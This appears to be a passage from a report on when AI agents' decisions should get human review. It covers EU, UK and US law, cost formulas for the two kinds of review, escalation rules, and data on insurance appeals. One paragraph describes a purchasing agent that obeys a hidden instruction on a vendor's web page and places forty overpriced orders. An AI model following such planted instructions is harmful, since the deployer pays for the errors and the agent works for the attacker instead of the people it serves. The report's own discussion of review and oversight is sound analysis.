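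Many organisations plan a similar arrangement, in which an agent recommends a decision and an employee confirms it. Suppose an agent recommends 1,000 refusals and staff confirm 995 of them. A vendor that supplied the agent might well be making decisions in the *SCHUFA* sense, even if its contract describes the output as advice. The judgment concerned two separate companies, so it doesn't directly settle the position of a single company that runs both steps. That company still has to show that its decisions are not solely automated, and a 99.5% agreement rate won't help it. The rate doesn't prove that staff approved refusals without checking them either, because staff should usually agree with an accurate agent. Records of what each employee examined would be better evidence.

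A law that applies only to solely automated decisions also gives deployers a reason to add a person who does very little. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) discusses "quasi-automation", researcher Ben Wagner's term for having a person rubber-stamp the output of an otherwise automatic process. Wagner warned in 2019 that adding such a person could exempt a decision from the rules without changing much else. *SCHUFA* narrows that loophole, as does any test that requires meaningful human involvement.

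The Court of Justice has also made it easier to object to automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), it held that a person can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that an organisation actually applied to their data. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to a regulator or court, which weighs the person's right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

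### The Uber fine

In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights association, complained to France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. According to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the complaint concerned the information Uber gave drivers, its transfers of their data outside the EU, and its automatic disconnection of their accounts. Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam, so the Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, led the investigation. It fined Uber €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in July 2024 for the data transfers.

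In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority (DPA) fined Uber €824,990,000 for unlawful automated decision-making. The case involved 171 French complainants and events from 2018 to 2022, according to a summary by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators (*Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*). When Uber's systems flagged suspected fraud, they temporarily deactivated the driver's account. Low customer ratings also led to temporary deactivation, or to permanent deactivation if the ratings stayed low. Drivers could not earn money through Uber while their accounts were deactivated.

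The Dutch regulator found what the CNIL called a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. It concluded that the decisions significantly affected drivers, because a driver with a blocked account can't take rides. It also found that Uber had breached a separate duty under Article 13 by telling drivers too little about the automated decisions. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the fine is the second-largest under the GDPR, after the €1.2 billion that Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023.

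Uber rejects the decision. In Reuters' *Netherlands* (2026), a spokesperson called the fine disproportionate and said the company's policies include human reviews and opportunities for drivers to dispute its decisions. The EDPB reports that Uber has stopped the violations and appealed, and that no court has given a final ruling. A court could still reduce the fine or reject the regulator's findings.

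Uber's statement and the regulator's finding could both be true. Uber may have human reviews in its policies now but have lacked them for certain kinds of deactivation between 2018 and 2022. It may also let drivers dispute decisions that no person looked at beforehand. That would be review on objection, which Article 22 permits only when an exception applies. If the courts uphold the fine, platforms will have good reason to think that an appeals process alone does not make an automatic suspension lawful.

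Adding a person may not be enough either. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a separate case, brought by drivers in Britain and Portugal whom Uber had dismissed for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had been involved in the dismissals, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic and treated the decisions as automated.

The case also shows how slowly a regulator can act. A driver whom Uber blocked in 2018 waited eight years for a ruling that the block was unlawful, and the fine goes to the Dutch state rather than to the drivers. Such enforcement may deter other companies, but it can't replace a quick review that restores a driver's account.

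EU legislators have since adopted a stricter rule for platforms. Under the Platform Work Directive of 2024, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, and it must answer a worker's request for review within two weeks. The rule has no exception for contracts or consent. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to turn the directive into national law. A directive generally binds private companies only through such laws, so a platform has to check the national law in each country where it operates.

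The EU's AI Act also covers human oversight, but mainly as a design requirement. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) describes Article 14, which applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk. The article covers human overseers' awareness of *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, and their ability to disregard, override or stop that output where appropriate. A deployer could satisfy this with either default, depending on the risks. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's high-risk duties, so deployers should check the current start date for their type of system.

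### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

The Commission also proposed changing Article 22 that month, in a package of amendments to EU data law called the Digital Omnibus. The proposed text replaced the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a statement that organisations may make such decisions if one of the existing conditions is met. It added that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

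The change from a right to a conditional permission may have little practical effect, because the conditions stay the same and the deployer still has to meet one of them. Supporters of the original wording could reply that courts rely on that wording in doubtful cases, and *SCHUFA* suggests that they do.

The clause about necessity would change much more. Suppose a small lender receives forty applications a week, which one employee could easily read. Under the regulators' narrow reading, the lender would struggle to show that full automation is necessary. Under the Commission's text, the employee's availability would no longer count against the lender, which could refuse applicants automatically and involve the employee only when someone objected. The proposal would therefore move some decisions from review by default to review on objection, without removing anyone's right to object.

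In *The Digital Omnibus*, European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil society groups, called this a proposal to weaken one of the GDPR's key safeguards. Member state governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, also had doubts. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the Council's first compromise text appeared to drop the structural changes to Article 22.

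Part of the idea later came back in a recital, an introductory paragraph that helps courts interpret a law but doesn't create rules by itself. In May 2026 a third compromise draft from the Council of the EU (2026) described Article 22 as a right again, as the current law does. But its recital 38 kept the Commission's explanation that an organisation may automate a decision even if a human could take it. The recital added that an organisation choosing between equally effective automated methods should use the less intrusive one. A court could follow the recital and read "necessary" more generously, or decide that the recital can't override the article.

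The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026) reports that the Council's presidency left the recital unchanged in the fourth draft. The same note lists the GDPR simplifications the presidency wanted to highlight, and automated decisions are not among them. By June, then, the Council was treating the point as a clarification rather than a reform.

Member states' ambassadors agreed the Council's negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, describes a 179-page text that followed a failed attempt two weeks earlier and further technical talks. Because the package was revised several times between June and October, a deployer who wants to know the Council's position on necessity should read Article 22 and recital 38 in the agreed text, document 14756/26, rather than earlier drafts.

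The agreed position is not law. Rijo reports that by late October the European Parliament had not adopted its own position, which it needs before negotiations can begin, and that its members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments. A joint draft report from two parliamentary committees largely preserved the safeguards on automated decisions that an earlier draft had proposed, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Meanwhile, the existing Article 22 still applies. A company that automates decisions its staff could easily take, and calls this necessary for a contract, is relying on a reform that may never pass.

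### The United Kingdom's move to review on objection

The UK kept the GDPR, including Article 22, when it left the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. An organisation may now automate most significant decisions without meeting one of the EU's three exceptions, but it must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

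For most decisions, the UK has therefore made review on objection the legal minimum. The old structure still applies to sensitive data. For example, to use health records in a significant decision without human involvement, an organisation still needs either explicit consent or a contractual or legal basis combined with a substantial public interest.

UK and EU law can give the same result. If a bank in France can show that automation is necessary for its loan contracts, the applicant has to ask for human intervention, as in Britain. The results differ when no EU exception applies, because a British company may then automate the decision and wait for objections, while a French one must involve a person first. A deployer that operates in both countries can use a separate setting for each, or use the EU setting everywhere and pay for some reviews that UK law doesn't require.

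Under the UK Act, a decision is not solely automated if it has "meaningful human involvement", so an organisation can't escape the safeguards just by having someone click "approve". Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights examined this test in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026. Crick reports that the committee concluded that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough. It wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output.

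Crick, a chief scientific adviser in the UK government writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need enough time and authority to conduct a real review. People who receive a decision need to know that AI influenced it and what happened in their case. This matters more in the UK than in the EU, because UK law now relies on affected people to start most reviews.

The committee also recommended that the government introduce an AI bill, require prior approval for high-risk systems and set up an independent oversight body by statute. These recommendations don't change what a deployer must do today.

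### California and Colorado

The United States has no federal equivalent of the GDPR's Article 22, so the rules depend on the state and the type of decision. California has adopted both defaults in different laws.

Its privacy regulations mostly rely on the affected person to object. From 1 January 2027, a business that makes significant decisions about people without human involvement must generally let them opt out of the automated process. It need not offer the opt-out if it lets them appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. The regulations leave that choice to the business. Many businesses will probably prefer appeals, because an opt-out requires a second, human process for everyone who uses it, while appeals require human review only when someone objects to a decision.

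California's legislators chose to require human review before employers act on some automated decisions about discipline and dismissal. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. According to SmarterArticles, which draws on several law firms' analyses, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely *primarily* on such a system, a human reviewer must corroborate its output before they act. The reviewer can use personnel records, managers' evaluations, work product, peer reviews and witness interviews. The employer may not use output that proves inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, or that the reviewer can't corroborate.

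SB 947 goes further than a power to override, because a termination can't go ahead until someone has found supporting evidence. Supervisors who can override a system may still let every termination through without looking. In 2018 a lawyer for Amazon told the US National Labor Relations Board that the company's system tracked warehouse workers' productivity and generated warnings and terminations "without input from supervisors". Amazon denied that it dismissed people automatically and said that supervisors could override the system. SmarterArticles recounts that about 300 of the roughly 2,500 full-time workers at a Baltimore warehouse lost their jobs for inefficiency in about a year.

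The duty applies only when an employer relies primarily on the system, so an employer can avoid it by relying on the system less. Employers and regulators will probably argue about where that line falls. A manager who starts with a productivity score and then writes two sentences of explanation could describe the score as one factor among several. It would be sensible to test that description by asking, as in *SCHUFA*, how often people depart from the output.

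The employer doesn't have to notify the worker until after it has acted. The notice must explain that the employer relied primarily on an automated system and that a person corroborated the output. The worker can then ask for a description of the data. The reviewer may therefore never hear that a worker's scanner was broken for a week, and the productivity score and the personnel record could contain the same mistake. An earlier bill, SB 7, would have required employers to tell workers in advance which systems they used, but Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, objecting to its notification requirements.

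The penalty is also small, at up to $500 per violation, and workers can't sue under the Act themselves. Suppose that corroborating a dismissal takes two hours of a manager's time and costs $120. An employer that cared only about this penalty would comply only if it saw at least a 24% chance of having to pay. Employers also worry about other claims from dismissed workers and about bad publicity, so their incentive to comply is probably stronger than that.

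Colorado relies more on objections. Its Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Act still needs detailed rules, and the Department of Law published an interim draft of them on 6 October 2026. In *Making review rights usable*, Contestability's comment filed on 24 October, Kerry Thornhill argues that people need more than an invitation to appeal. An employer might tell a rejected applicant that it considered "employment information", which gives the applicant nothing to check. If the employer explained that the system had counted four months of relevant experience and required twelve, the applicant could check whether it had missed the other eight.

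Thornhill also proposes protecting people from avoidable harm while a review is pending, and recording what the human reviewer considered at the time. Protection during the review would bring Colorado's system closer to review by default, because an objection would partly put the decision on hold until someone reviewed it. These are proposals from one commenter, and the department has not adopted them. Deployers won't know exactly what Colorado's review involves until the department issues the final rules.

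### The three cases under these laws

A coding agent that deletes files on its user's computer isn't making a decision about a person, so these laws leave the choice of default almost entirely to the developer, the deployer and the user. Other duties can still apply. For example, if the agent destroys customers' records, the deployer may have broken the GDPR's separate rules on keeping personal data secure.

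An insurer has much less freedom. In the EU, a fully automated refusal to cover treatment would use health data, so the insurer would need explicit consent or a suitable law. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed clinician to make any refusal based on medical necessity. The rule does not cover every health plan, because federal law governs many plans that employers fund themselves. A national US insurer therefore has to sort its refusals by state and type of plan before choosing a default.

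For a delivery platform, the rules on suspending a courier's account depend on where the courier works. In an EU country that has implemented the Platform Work Directive, a person must make the decision to suspend the account. In Seattle, the platform must usually give notice and wait before suspending it. In California, SB 947 will cover couriers only if they and the platform meet its definitions of worker and employer, which platforms are likely to contest. In many other places, no law stops the platform from suspending the account automatically, and the courier has only the appeals process that the platform chooses to provide.

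Even a law that requires review beforehand leaves some choices to the deployer. Most of these rules mainly affect decisions that go against someone. California's rule on medical refusals, for example, doesn't prevent an insurer from approving treatment automatically. Its agent could grant straightforward requests and send every proposed refusal to a clinician. The deployer also decides how many cases each reviewer handles and what evidence the reviewer sees.

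Once a deployer knows which reviews are compulsory, it should keep them out of the ordinary settings menu and place them among the requirements that only an administrator controls. Otherwise, a team leader with a backlog could switch off a review, perhaps without realising that the law requires it.

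## Comparing the costs of the two defaults

If the law allows either default, a deployer can compare their drawbacks. Review by default takes more of reviewers' time, while review on objection usually leaves more errors uncorrected. A fair comparison counts the drawbacks for everyone, including those that don't appear in the deployer's accounts.

### The formulas

The comparison is per decision. The values in the last column are invented, for an example worked through below.

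| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| e | Chance that the agent's decision is wrong | 0.2 |
| L | Loss from a wrong decision that nobody corrects | $2,000 |
| c | Cost of one human review | $30 |
| D | Cost of delay while the decision waits for review | $0 |
| r | Catch rate of review by default | 0.6 or 0.136 |
| q | Share of wrongly treated people who object | 0.15 |
| u | Share of rightly treated people who object | 0.05 |
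| k | A person's cost of objecting | $50 |
| s | Chance that a review after an objection corrects an error | 0.8 |
| m | Share of the loss that a late correction cannot undo | 0 |

**Review by default costs an average of c + D + eL(1 − r) per decision.** The review costs c and the delay costs D, whether or not the agent was right. The agent is wrong with probability e, the reviewer misses a share 1 − r of those errors, and each missed error costs L.

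**Review on objection costs [eq + (1 − e)u](c + k) + eL[1 − qs(1 − m)].** The first bracket is the share of decisions that people object to, made up of eq from people the agent treated wrongly and (1 − e)u from people it treated rightly. Each objection adds c for the deployer's review and k for the person's time, paperwork and worry. The last bracket is the share of the loss that remains. A correction requires the person to object (q) and the reviewer to recognise the error (s), and it recovers only 1 − m of the loss.

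Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, defends appeals because they use what the losing party knows about mistakes, so the higher court has to hear only some of the cases. In the formula, this argument supports review on objection to the extent that q is larger than u.

### A refused treatment

Suppose an insurer's agent refuses requests for non-urgent treatment, and one refusal in five is wrong. A wrongly refused patient who never gets the treatment loses health worth $2,000 more than the insurer would have spent on it. Waiting for a review does no harm, so a late approval fully corrects the error.

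Under review on objection, 3% of refusals are wrong and lead to an objection (0.2 × 0.15), and 4% are right but still lead to one (0.8 × 0.05). At $80 each, these objections cost an average of $5.60 per refusal. They recover 12% of the expected $400 loss (0.15 × 0.8), leaving $352.

| | Reviewing and objecting | Remaining loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review by default, r = 0.6 | $30 | $160 | $190 |
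| Review by default, r = 0.136 | $30 | $345.60 | $375.60 |
| Review on objection | $5.60 | $352 | $357.60 |

Review by default costs slightly more than half as much as review on objection when the reviewer catches 60% of errors. When the reviewer catches 13.6%, a rate researchers have measured, review by default costs $18 more than review on objection.

About 43% of the refusals that patients challenge are wrong, compared with 20% of all refusals. Correcting an error costs about $233 through objections and $250 through the better reviewer. Review on objection is still the worse default because it corrects only 24 errors per thousand refusals, while the better reviewer corrects 120.

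Setting the two formulas equal gives the catch rate at which they cost the same:

break-even r = qs(1 − m) + {c + D − [eq + (1 − e)u](c + k)} / eL

To break even, the reviewer must save as much as objections would have recovered, which is 12% of the $400 loss, plus the extra $24.40 spent on reviewing, which is another 6.1%. The break-even catch rate is therefore 18.1%.

If the harm is irreversible, objections recover nothing, so m is 1. Review on objection then costs $405.60, and the break-even catch rate falls to 0.061, so even the reviewer who misses more than 86% of errors is now worth paying for.

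American courts weigh similar factors when a government agency stops someone's benefits. According to the U.S. Reports summary of *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a court considers the private interest at stake, the risk of error and the probable value of extra safeguards, and the burden on the government. These correspond roughly to L, to e and r, and to c. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required a hearing before officials stopped welfare payments, which provide "essential food, clothing, housing, and medical care" (Justia summary). Back pay can't undo a month without food, so m was high. In *Mathews*, the court accepted a hearing after disability benefits had stopped. According to Encyclopedia.com's *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a beneficiary who won that hearing received full retroactive relief, which suggests a lower m. Neither case binds a private insurer, but the difference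 between them follows the same logic.

The formulas favour review on objection because they assume that nobody can object after a review by default, although a deployer can offer both and some laws require it. If patients objected at the same rates after a human review, and those objections succeeded as often, the combination would cost about $175 with the better reviewer and $339 with the worse one. Even the worse reviewer would then be worth having, because the break-even catch rate for adding review by default to an objection process is only about 0.085. These estimates are probably somewhat optimistic, because the errors that survive a first review may be the hardest to spot, and patients may not object once they hear that a person has checked.

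### Private and total cost

The insurer pays only for the reviews, which cost it $30 per refusal under review by default and $2.10 under review on objection (7% of $30). For 10,000 refusals a month, that comes to $300,000 and $21,000 respectively. The patients pay the $50 for each objection and bear the loss from each error. The insurer would therefore prefer review on objection even with the better reviewer, although that choice raises the total cost by $167.60 per refusal, or almost $1.7 million a month.

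*The Fundamental Divergence Between the Private and the Social Motive* (Shavell 1997) describes the same kind of gap in litigation, where people ignore the legal costs their decisions impose on others. In *On the Design of the Appeals Process* (Shavell 2009), the gap leads to too many appeals, because appellants don't pay the other side's costs or the court's. If objecting to an agent's decisions is free, people could likewise object too often, and this would show up in u. In the example, however, the larger distortion is on the deployer's side.

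A regulator could narrow the gap by making the deployer bear part of the loss. With the better reviewer, the insurer would switch to review by default once it bore about 14.5% of the uncorrected loss, or roughly $291 per error. That assumes someone finds every error. If auditors found only one in ten, the charge would have to be about $2,900 for each error found. The risk of a reputation for unfair refusals could also give the insurer some incentive to review, but patients would need to know which insurers refuse unfairly.

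The insurer's incentive is even worse if it keeps the money it would have spent on the treatment. Each successful objection then makes it pay for a review and a treatment, so it has a financial reason to keep both q and s low.

### A routine coding command

The result reverses when errors are rare and cheap. Suppose a coding agent is about to run a routine command that has a 0.1% chance of doing $500 of damage, and checking it takes $1 of the user's time. The expected loss is $0.50, so even a perfect review would cost more than it saves.

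The user here bears the cost of both the review and the error, so their own cost is about the same as the total cost, and turning off these prompts is probably sensible. That changes if the same agent can reach a live customer database. At the same error rate, a $200,000 loss makes the expected cost of the command $200, and much of it may fall on customers who have no say in the setting. The two commands therefore need different defaults.

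A cheaper check can be worthwhile where a full review is not. In Shavell's example from 2009, an appeal costs society $100,000 and a reversal is worth $250,000, so a full appeal is worth its cost only if the chance of success exceeds 40%. Shavell adds a $20,000 preliminary look that sorts cases into those with a 10% chance and those with a 90% chance. With these figures, the preliminary look becomes worthwhile when the initial chance of success reaches about 23%. For the coding command, an automated reviewer that cost two cents and stopped most harmful commands could serve as the preliminary look, as long as it didn't block too many harmless ones.

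### Busy reviewers

The deployer can't set c, D and r independently. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a review team as a single queue in which work arrives at random. The average wait before someone starts on a case is:

wait = [ρ / (1 − ρ)] × [(1 + v²) / 2] × average review time

Here ρ is the share of the team's capacity in use, and v measures how much review times vary (their standard deviation divided by their average). Suppose reviews average six minutes and v is 1. The average wait is then six minutes when the team is at 50% of capacity, 54 minutes at 90%, and 114 minutes at 95%. A modest rise in the number of decisions can therefore cause a large rise in D.

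In the same model, a reviewer with a backlog who wants to keep the whole workflow moving will rationally check fewer outputs and spend less time on each. A deployer that measures r during a pilot with few cases may so overestimate its value in the full service. If the catch rate in the refusal example fell from 0.6 to 0.15 under load, review by default would no longer be the cheaper choice, even before counting the longer wait.

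A deployer can hire more reviewers, but paying for some idle time raises c. It can also send fewer cases to review. In the refusal example, it could afford to do a good deal of either, because with the better reviewer, review by default keeps its advantage until D reaches $167.60 per refusal.

### What the formulas leave out

Reviewers also reverse some correct decisions, which the formulas ignore. Suppose the reviewer wrongly reverses 5% of correct refusals, at a loss of $2,000 each. This adds $80 to the cost of review by default (0.8 × 0.05 × $2,000) but only $4 to the cost of review on objection, where the reviewer sees few correct refusals. With the better reviewer, review by default still costs less ($270 against $361.60), but it would cost more if the reviewer wrongly reversed more than about 11% of correct refusals.

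Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, account for reviewer mistakes in their rule for sending cases to a person. They show that review makes final decisions more accurate only if the reviewer is right more often than the model on the same cases. They tested this on a model that predicts when the Columbia River becomes too warm for salmon. On the days their rule sent to review, the break-even accuracy was about 93%, so a reviewer who was right 90% of the time would have made the results worse. Reviewers of a good agent therefore need to be very accurate, or at least to see only the cases the agent is more likely to get wrong.

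The analysis also assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the true answer, which is false when the reviewer works from the same incomplete file as the agent. A deployer that measures r on the agent's real errors has already accounted for this, but one that uses obvious planted errors will probably overestimate r.

Errors can also be correlated. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of a purchasing agent that reads a vendor's web page with a hidden instruction to ignore a rival. The agent then places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review. A clerk who misread the page would have placed one bad order. If the first wrong command in the coding example led to thirty-nine more, catching it would save $20,000, and a $1 check would save an expected $20.

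If errors don't repeat, the cheapest policy in the book's cost model is to review nothing whenever the expected harm from an action is less than the cost of a review. If errors spread at the rate the book assumes and the harm is 80% of the review cost, the cheapest policy leaves only 8% of actions unreviewed. The 8% is only an illustration because, according to the book, nobody has estimated these parameters in a real deployment. Repetition can also help review on objection, because one successful objection may lead the deployer to fix the same error for everyone, but only if the deployer looks for the other cases.

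Rare catastrophes are a harder problem, because eL depends on a probability that nobody can measure well. If an agent makes 3,000 decisions without a catastrophe, a standard statistical bound only rules out rates above about one in a thousand. For a $100 million loss, the expected cost could still be as high as about $100,000 per decision. Using an average also means treating a one-in-a-million chance of bankruptcy as equal to a small certain fee, which few companies would do. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for choosing how much human review an agent needs, and the method lets an organisation add a separate limit on severe losses. The limit could cap the probability of a given disaster or the average loss in the worst few percent of cases.

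Some losses don't fit the formula because money is a poor measure of them. Losing $2,000 is an inconvenience to one patient and means eviction for another, but L is the same for both. The formula also misses part of what is wrong when a company improperly withholds a $100 refund. The company gains what the customer loses, so the total loss is close to zero, but few people would conclude that the decision doesn't need correcting. A designer can count only the affected party's loss, or give it more weight, but should say so, because either choice is a judgement about fairness.

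### Escalation rules

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) gives one of several published rules for when an agent should ask a person. The agent should escalate when its probability of being right is below 1 − c/L. The formulas above give the same rule if reviewers are perfect, delay does no harm and nobody can object. The threshold is 98.5% for the refused treatment and 99.8% for the coding command. An agent that is right 80% of the time should therefore send its refusals to a person, while one that is right 99.9% of the time should run the command without asking.

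The assumption that nobody can object matters when reviewers catch few errors. In the refusal example, using the reviewer who catches 13.6% of errors costs $375.60, compared with $400 for no review. Reviewing decisions only when someone objects costs less than either, but a rule that compares only acting with escalating leaves out this option.

Yu and colleagues add that the threshold for review should depend on which mistake the agent might be making. In their river example, missing a dangerously warm day is weighted 100 times as heavily as a review, and a false alarm three times as heavily. If the reviewer is always right, a prediction of safe water should go to a person when it has more than a 1% chance of being wrong, while a prediction of danger should go only when that chance is above 33%. An insurer could likewise send refusals to review at a lower chance of error than approvals.

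Other rules use simpler triggers. *Think Before You Act* (2026) has the agent hand over any action that is prohibited, irreversible or of uncertain permissibility. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) uses low confidence, irreversibility and a spending limit. Irreversibility is a good reason not to rely on later objections, because it raises m, but it doesn't show that a review is worthwhile, since deleting a temporary file may be irreversible but harmless. A spending limit helps by roughly capping L, although an email that costs nothing to send can do more damage than a large purchase.

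*A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI* (Sarker, 2026) defines risk as impact × (1 − confidence), which is close to eL. It treats legal requirements as constraints that no saving can outweigh.

All the rules that rely on confidence need a good estimate of e for each case, and the agent's own estimate may be poor. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on tasks such as loan approval and content moderation. The models' implied estimates of their own accuracy ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%. The researchers then trained one model to work out the expected costs before deciding. It made almost no mistakes when they supplied its accuracy, but scored only about 84% when they didn't, because the training had taught it to calculate the costs but not how often it was wrong.

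The quality of an agent's confidence estimates affects the cost of review. Chatrath and colleagues compared 16 systems on 750 audits of patient records, using each system's stated confidence to decide which audits went to a person. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach 76% reliability with reviewers assumed to be right 90% of the time, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed it for 29.6%. At $30 a review, that difference would cost $28,800 for every 10,000 cases. A deployer should therefore test an agent's confidence against its record on similar cases before using it to decide which cases a person reviews.

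## Estimating who will object

The refused-treatment example assumed that 15% of wrongly treated people would object. A designer needs a real figure for this share, which is q in the cost formulas. A deployer can easily measure its overall *objection rate*, the share of people subject to a decision who ask for a review. It can't measure q the same way, because it doesn't know how many of the people who stayed silent were wrongly treated.

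US health insurance is the best-documented example of review on objection. A refusal stands unless the patient or the doctor appeals, and the federal government collects figures on how often they do. These figures combine refusals by people and by software, because insurers don't yet have to report them separately. They are good evidence of how people react to a refusal, but they can't show how often an AI system refuses wrongly.

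### Appeals in Medicare Advantage

In 2024 about 33 million Americans got their Medicare cover from private insurers, under a scheme called Medicare Advantage. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, analyses what those insurers reported to the government. The insurers decided 52.8 million requests that year and denied 4.1 million (7.7%) in full or in part. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials (roughly 470,000), and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the denials they reconsidered (roughly 380,000). Some 3.6 million denials stood because nobody appealed.

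Appeals have become slightly more common. People appealed 7.5% of denials in 2019, 11.7% in 2023 and 11.5% in 2024. Insurers reversed more than 80% of the appealed denials in each of those years.

Appeal and reversal rates vary widely between insurers. Patients and doctors appealed 1.6% of denials by Kaiser Foundation Health Plan and 19.9% of those by CVS Health. Kaiser reversed 51.0% of the denials it reconsidered, and Centene reversed 95.5%. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated medical group, so its doctors may be less inclined to appeal its denials.

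The rates also vary with the service. In June 2026 the inspector general of the US health department published two reports on care after a hospital stay, using June 2024 data from 19 insurers. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* covers skilled nursing facilities, and *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* covers long-term hospitals and rehabilitation facilities. People appealed only about a third of the denials in the second report, according to Henry's *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage*, an article for the American Medical Association, which campaigns against prior authorization. The table adds KFF's figures for traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself. The last column multiplies the two before it.

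| Type of denial | Appealed | Reversed on appeal | Reversed, as a share of all denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, all services, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% |
| Medicare Advantage, skilled nursing facilities, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Medicare Advantage, long-term hospitals and rehabilitation, June 2024 | About a third | 36% and 43% | 12–14% |
| Traditional Medicare, ambulance transport, 2022 | 19.6% | 26.3% | 5.2% |
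| Traditional Medicare, hospital outpatient services, 2022 | 6.6% | 22.2% | 1.5% |
| Traditional Medicare, medical equipment, 2022 | 1.5% | 63.9% | 1.0% |

A designer who took an objection rate from the wrong row could be off by a factor of twenty. AHIP, the insurers' trade association, rejected the inspector general's reports. According to Connole, it complained that they ignore wide variations in the cost and quality of this kind of care. Those variations are a reason to check such requests carefully, but they don't explain why insurers reversed 95% of the nursing facility denials that people appealed.

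### Why the 2025 figures don't continue the series

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 insurers reversed 67% of the denials that people appealed in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care (private plans for people on low incomes) and 43% in plans from the federal marketplace set up under the Affordable Care Act. The 67% and the earlier 80.7% come from series that measure different things, so the difference between them does not show a fall.

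The 2025 figures cover only non-urgent requests and only the largest insurers. Insurers did not have to report how many appeals they received, so KFF weighted their percentages by enrolment. This can change the result a good deal. Suppose two insurers have the same number of members, and one reverses 90% of 9,000 appealed denials while the other reverses 40% of 1,000. Together they reverse 85%, but the average weighted by enrolment is 65%. The real data may have a similar problem, since Kaiser has both a low appeal rate and a low reversal rate. Without the counts, nobody can calculate an objection rate for 2025 from these figures.

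Comparing the three markets is also risky. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, which doesn't happen in the other two markets. KFF notes that the inspector general has suggested this gives Medicare Advantage insurers a reason to review the first appeal more carefully. A reversal rate therefore depends on how willing the reviewer is to admit mistakes as well as how many there were.

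### How many unappealed denials were wrong

Suppose that every reversal in 2024 corrected an error and that every denial an insurer upheld was right. Then 9.3% of all denials were wrong (11.5% × 80.7%) and 2.2% were right. The other 88.5% never reached an appeal. If x is the share of those that were wrong, then:

share of all denials that were wrong = 9.3% + 88.5% × x

| Unappealed denials that were wrong (x) | All denials that were wrong | Wrongly denied people who appealed (q) |
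|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.3% | 100% |
| 5% | 13.7% | 68% |
| 25% | 31.4% | 30% |
| 80.7% | 80.7% | 11.5% |
| 100% | 97.8% | 9.5% |

The appeal figures are consistent with every row, so the true share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 9.3% to 97.8%. More appeals data of the same kind wouldn't narrow the range. An insurer could cite the first row to claim that its appeals process catches every wrong denial, while a critic could cite the fourth to claim that four in five denials are wrong. The critic's claim would follow only if the people who appealed were a random sample of everyone denied. They almost certainly weren't, since patients with a strong case or a persistent doctor are more likely to appeal.

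Both ends of the range are uncertain. Insurers may have upheld some denials that were wrong. KFF also notes that a reversal may mean only that the original request lacked a document, in which case the denial was right based on the file the insurer had but wrong on the facts. A designer should decide whether such a denial counts as an error before measuring anything. If an agent refuses a claim because a form is missing, asking for the form would help, but better software may not.

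The trend since 2019 is weak evidence about the denials nobody appealed. If people appealed the clearest mistakes first, a rise in appeals should have brought in weaker cases and lowered the reversal rate. The share of denials appealed rose by half, but the reversal rate stayed above 80%. This could mean that many strong cases remained among the unappealed denials. It could also mean that insurers became more willing to reverse their decisions, or that doctors got better at supplying missing documents on appeal.

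### Why people don't object

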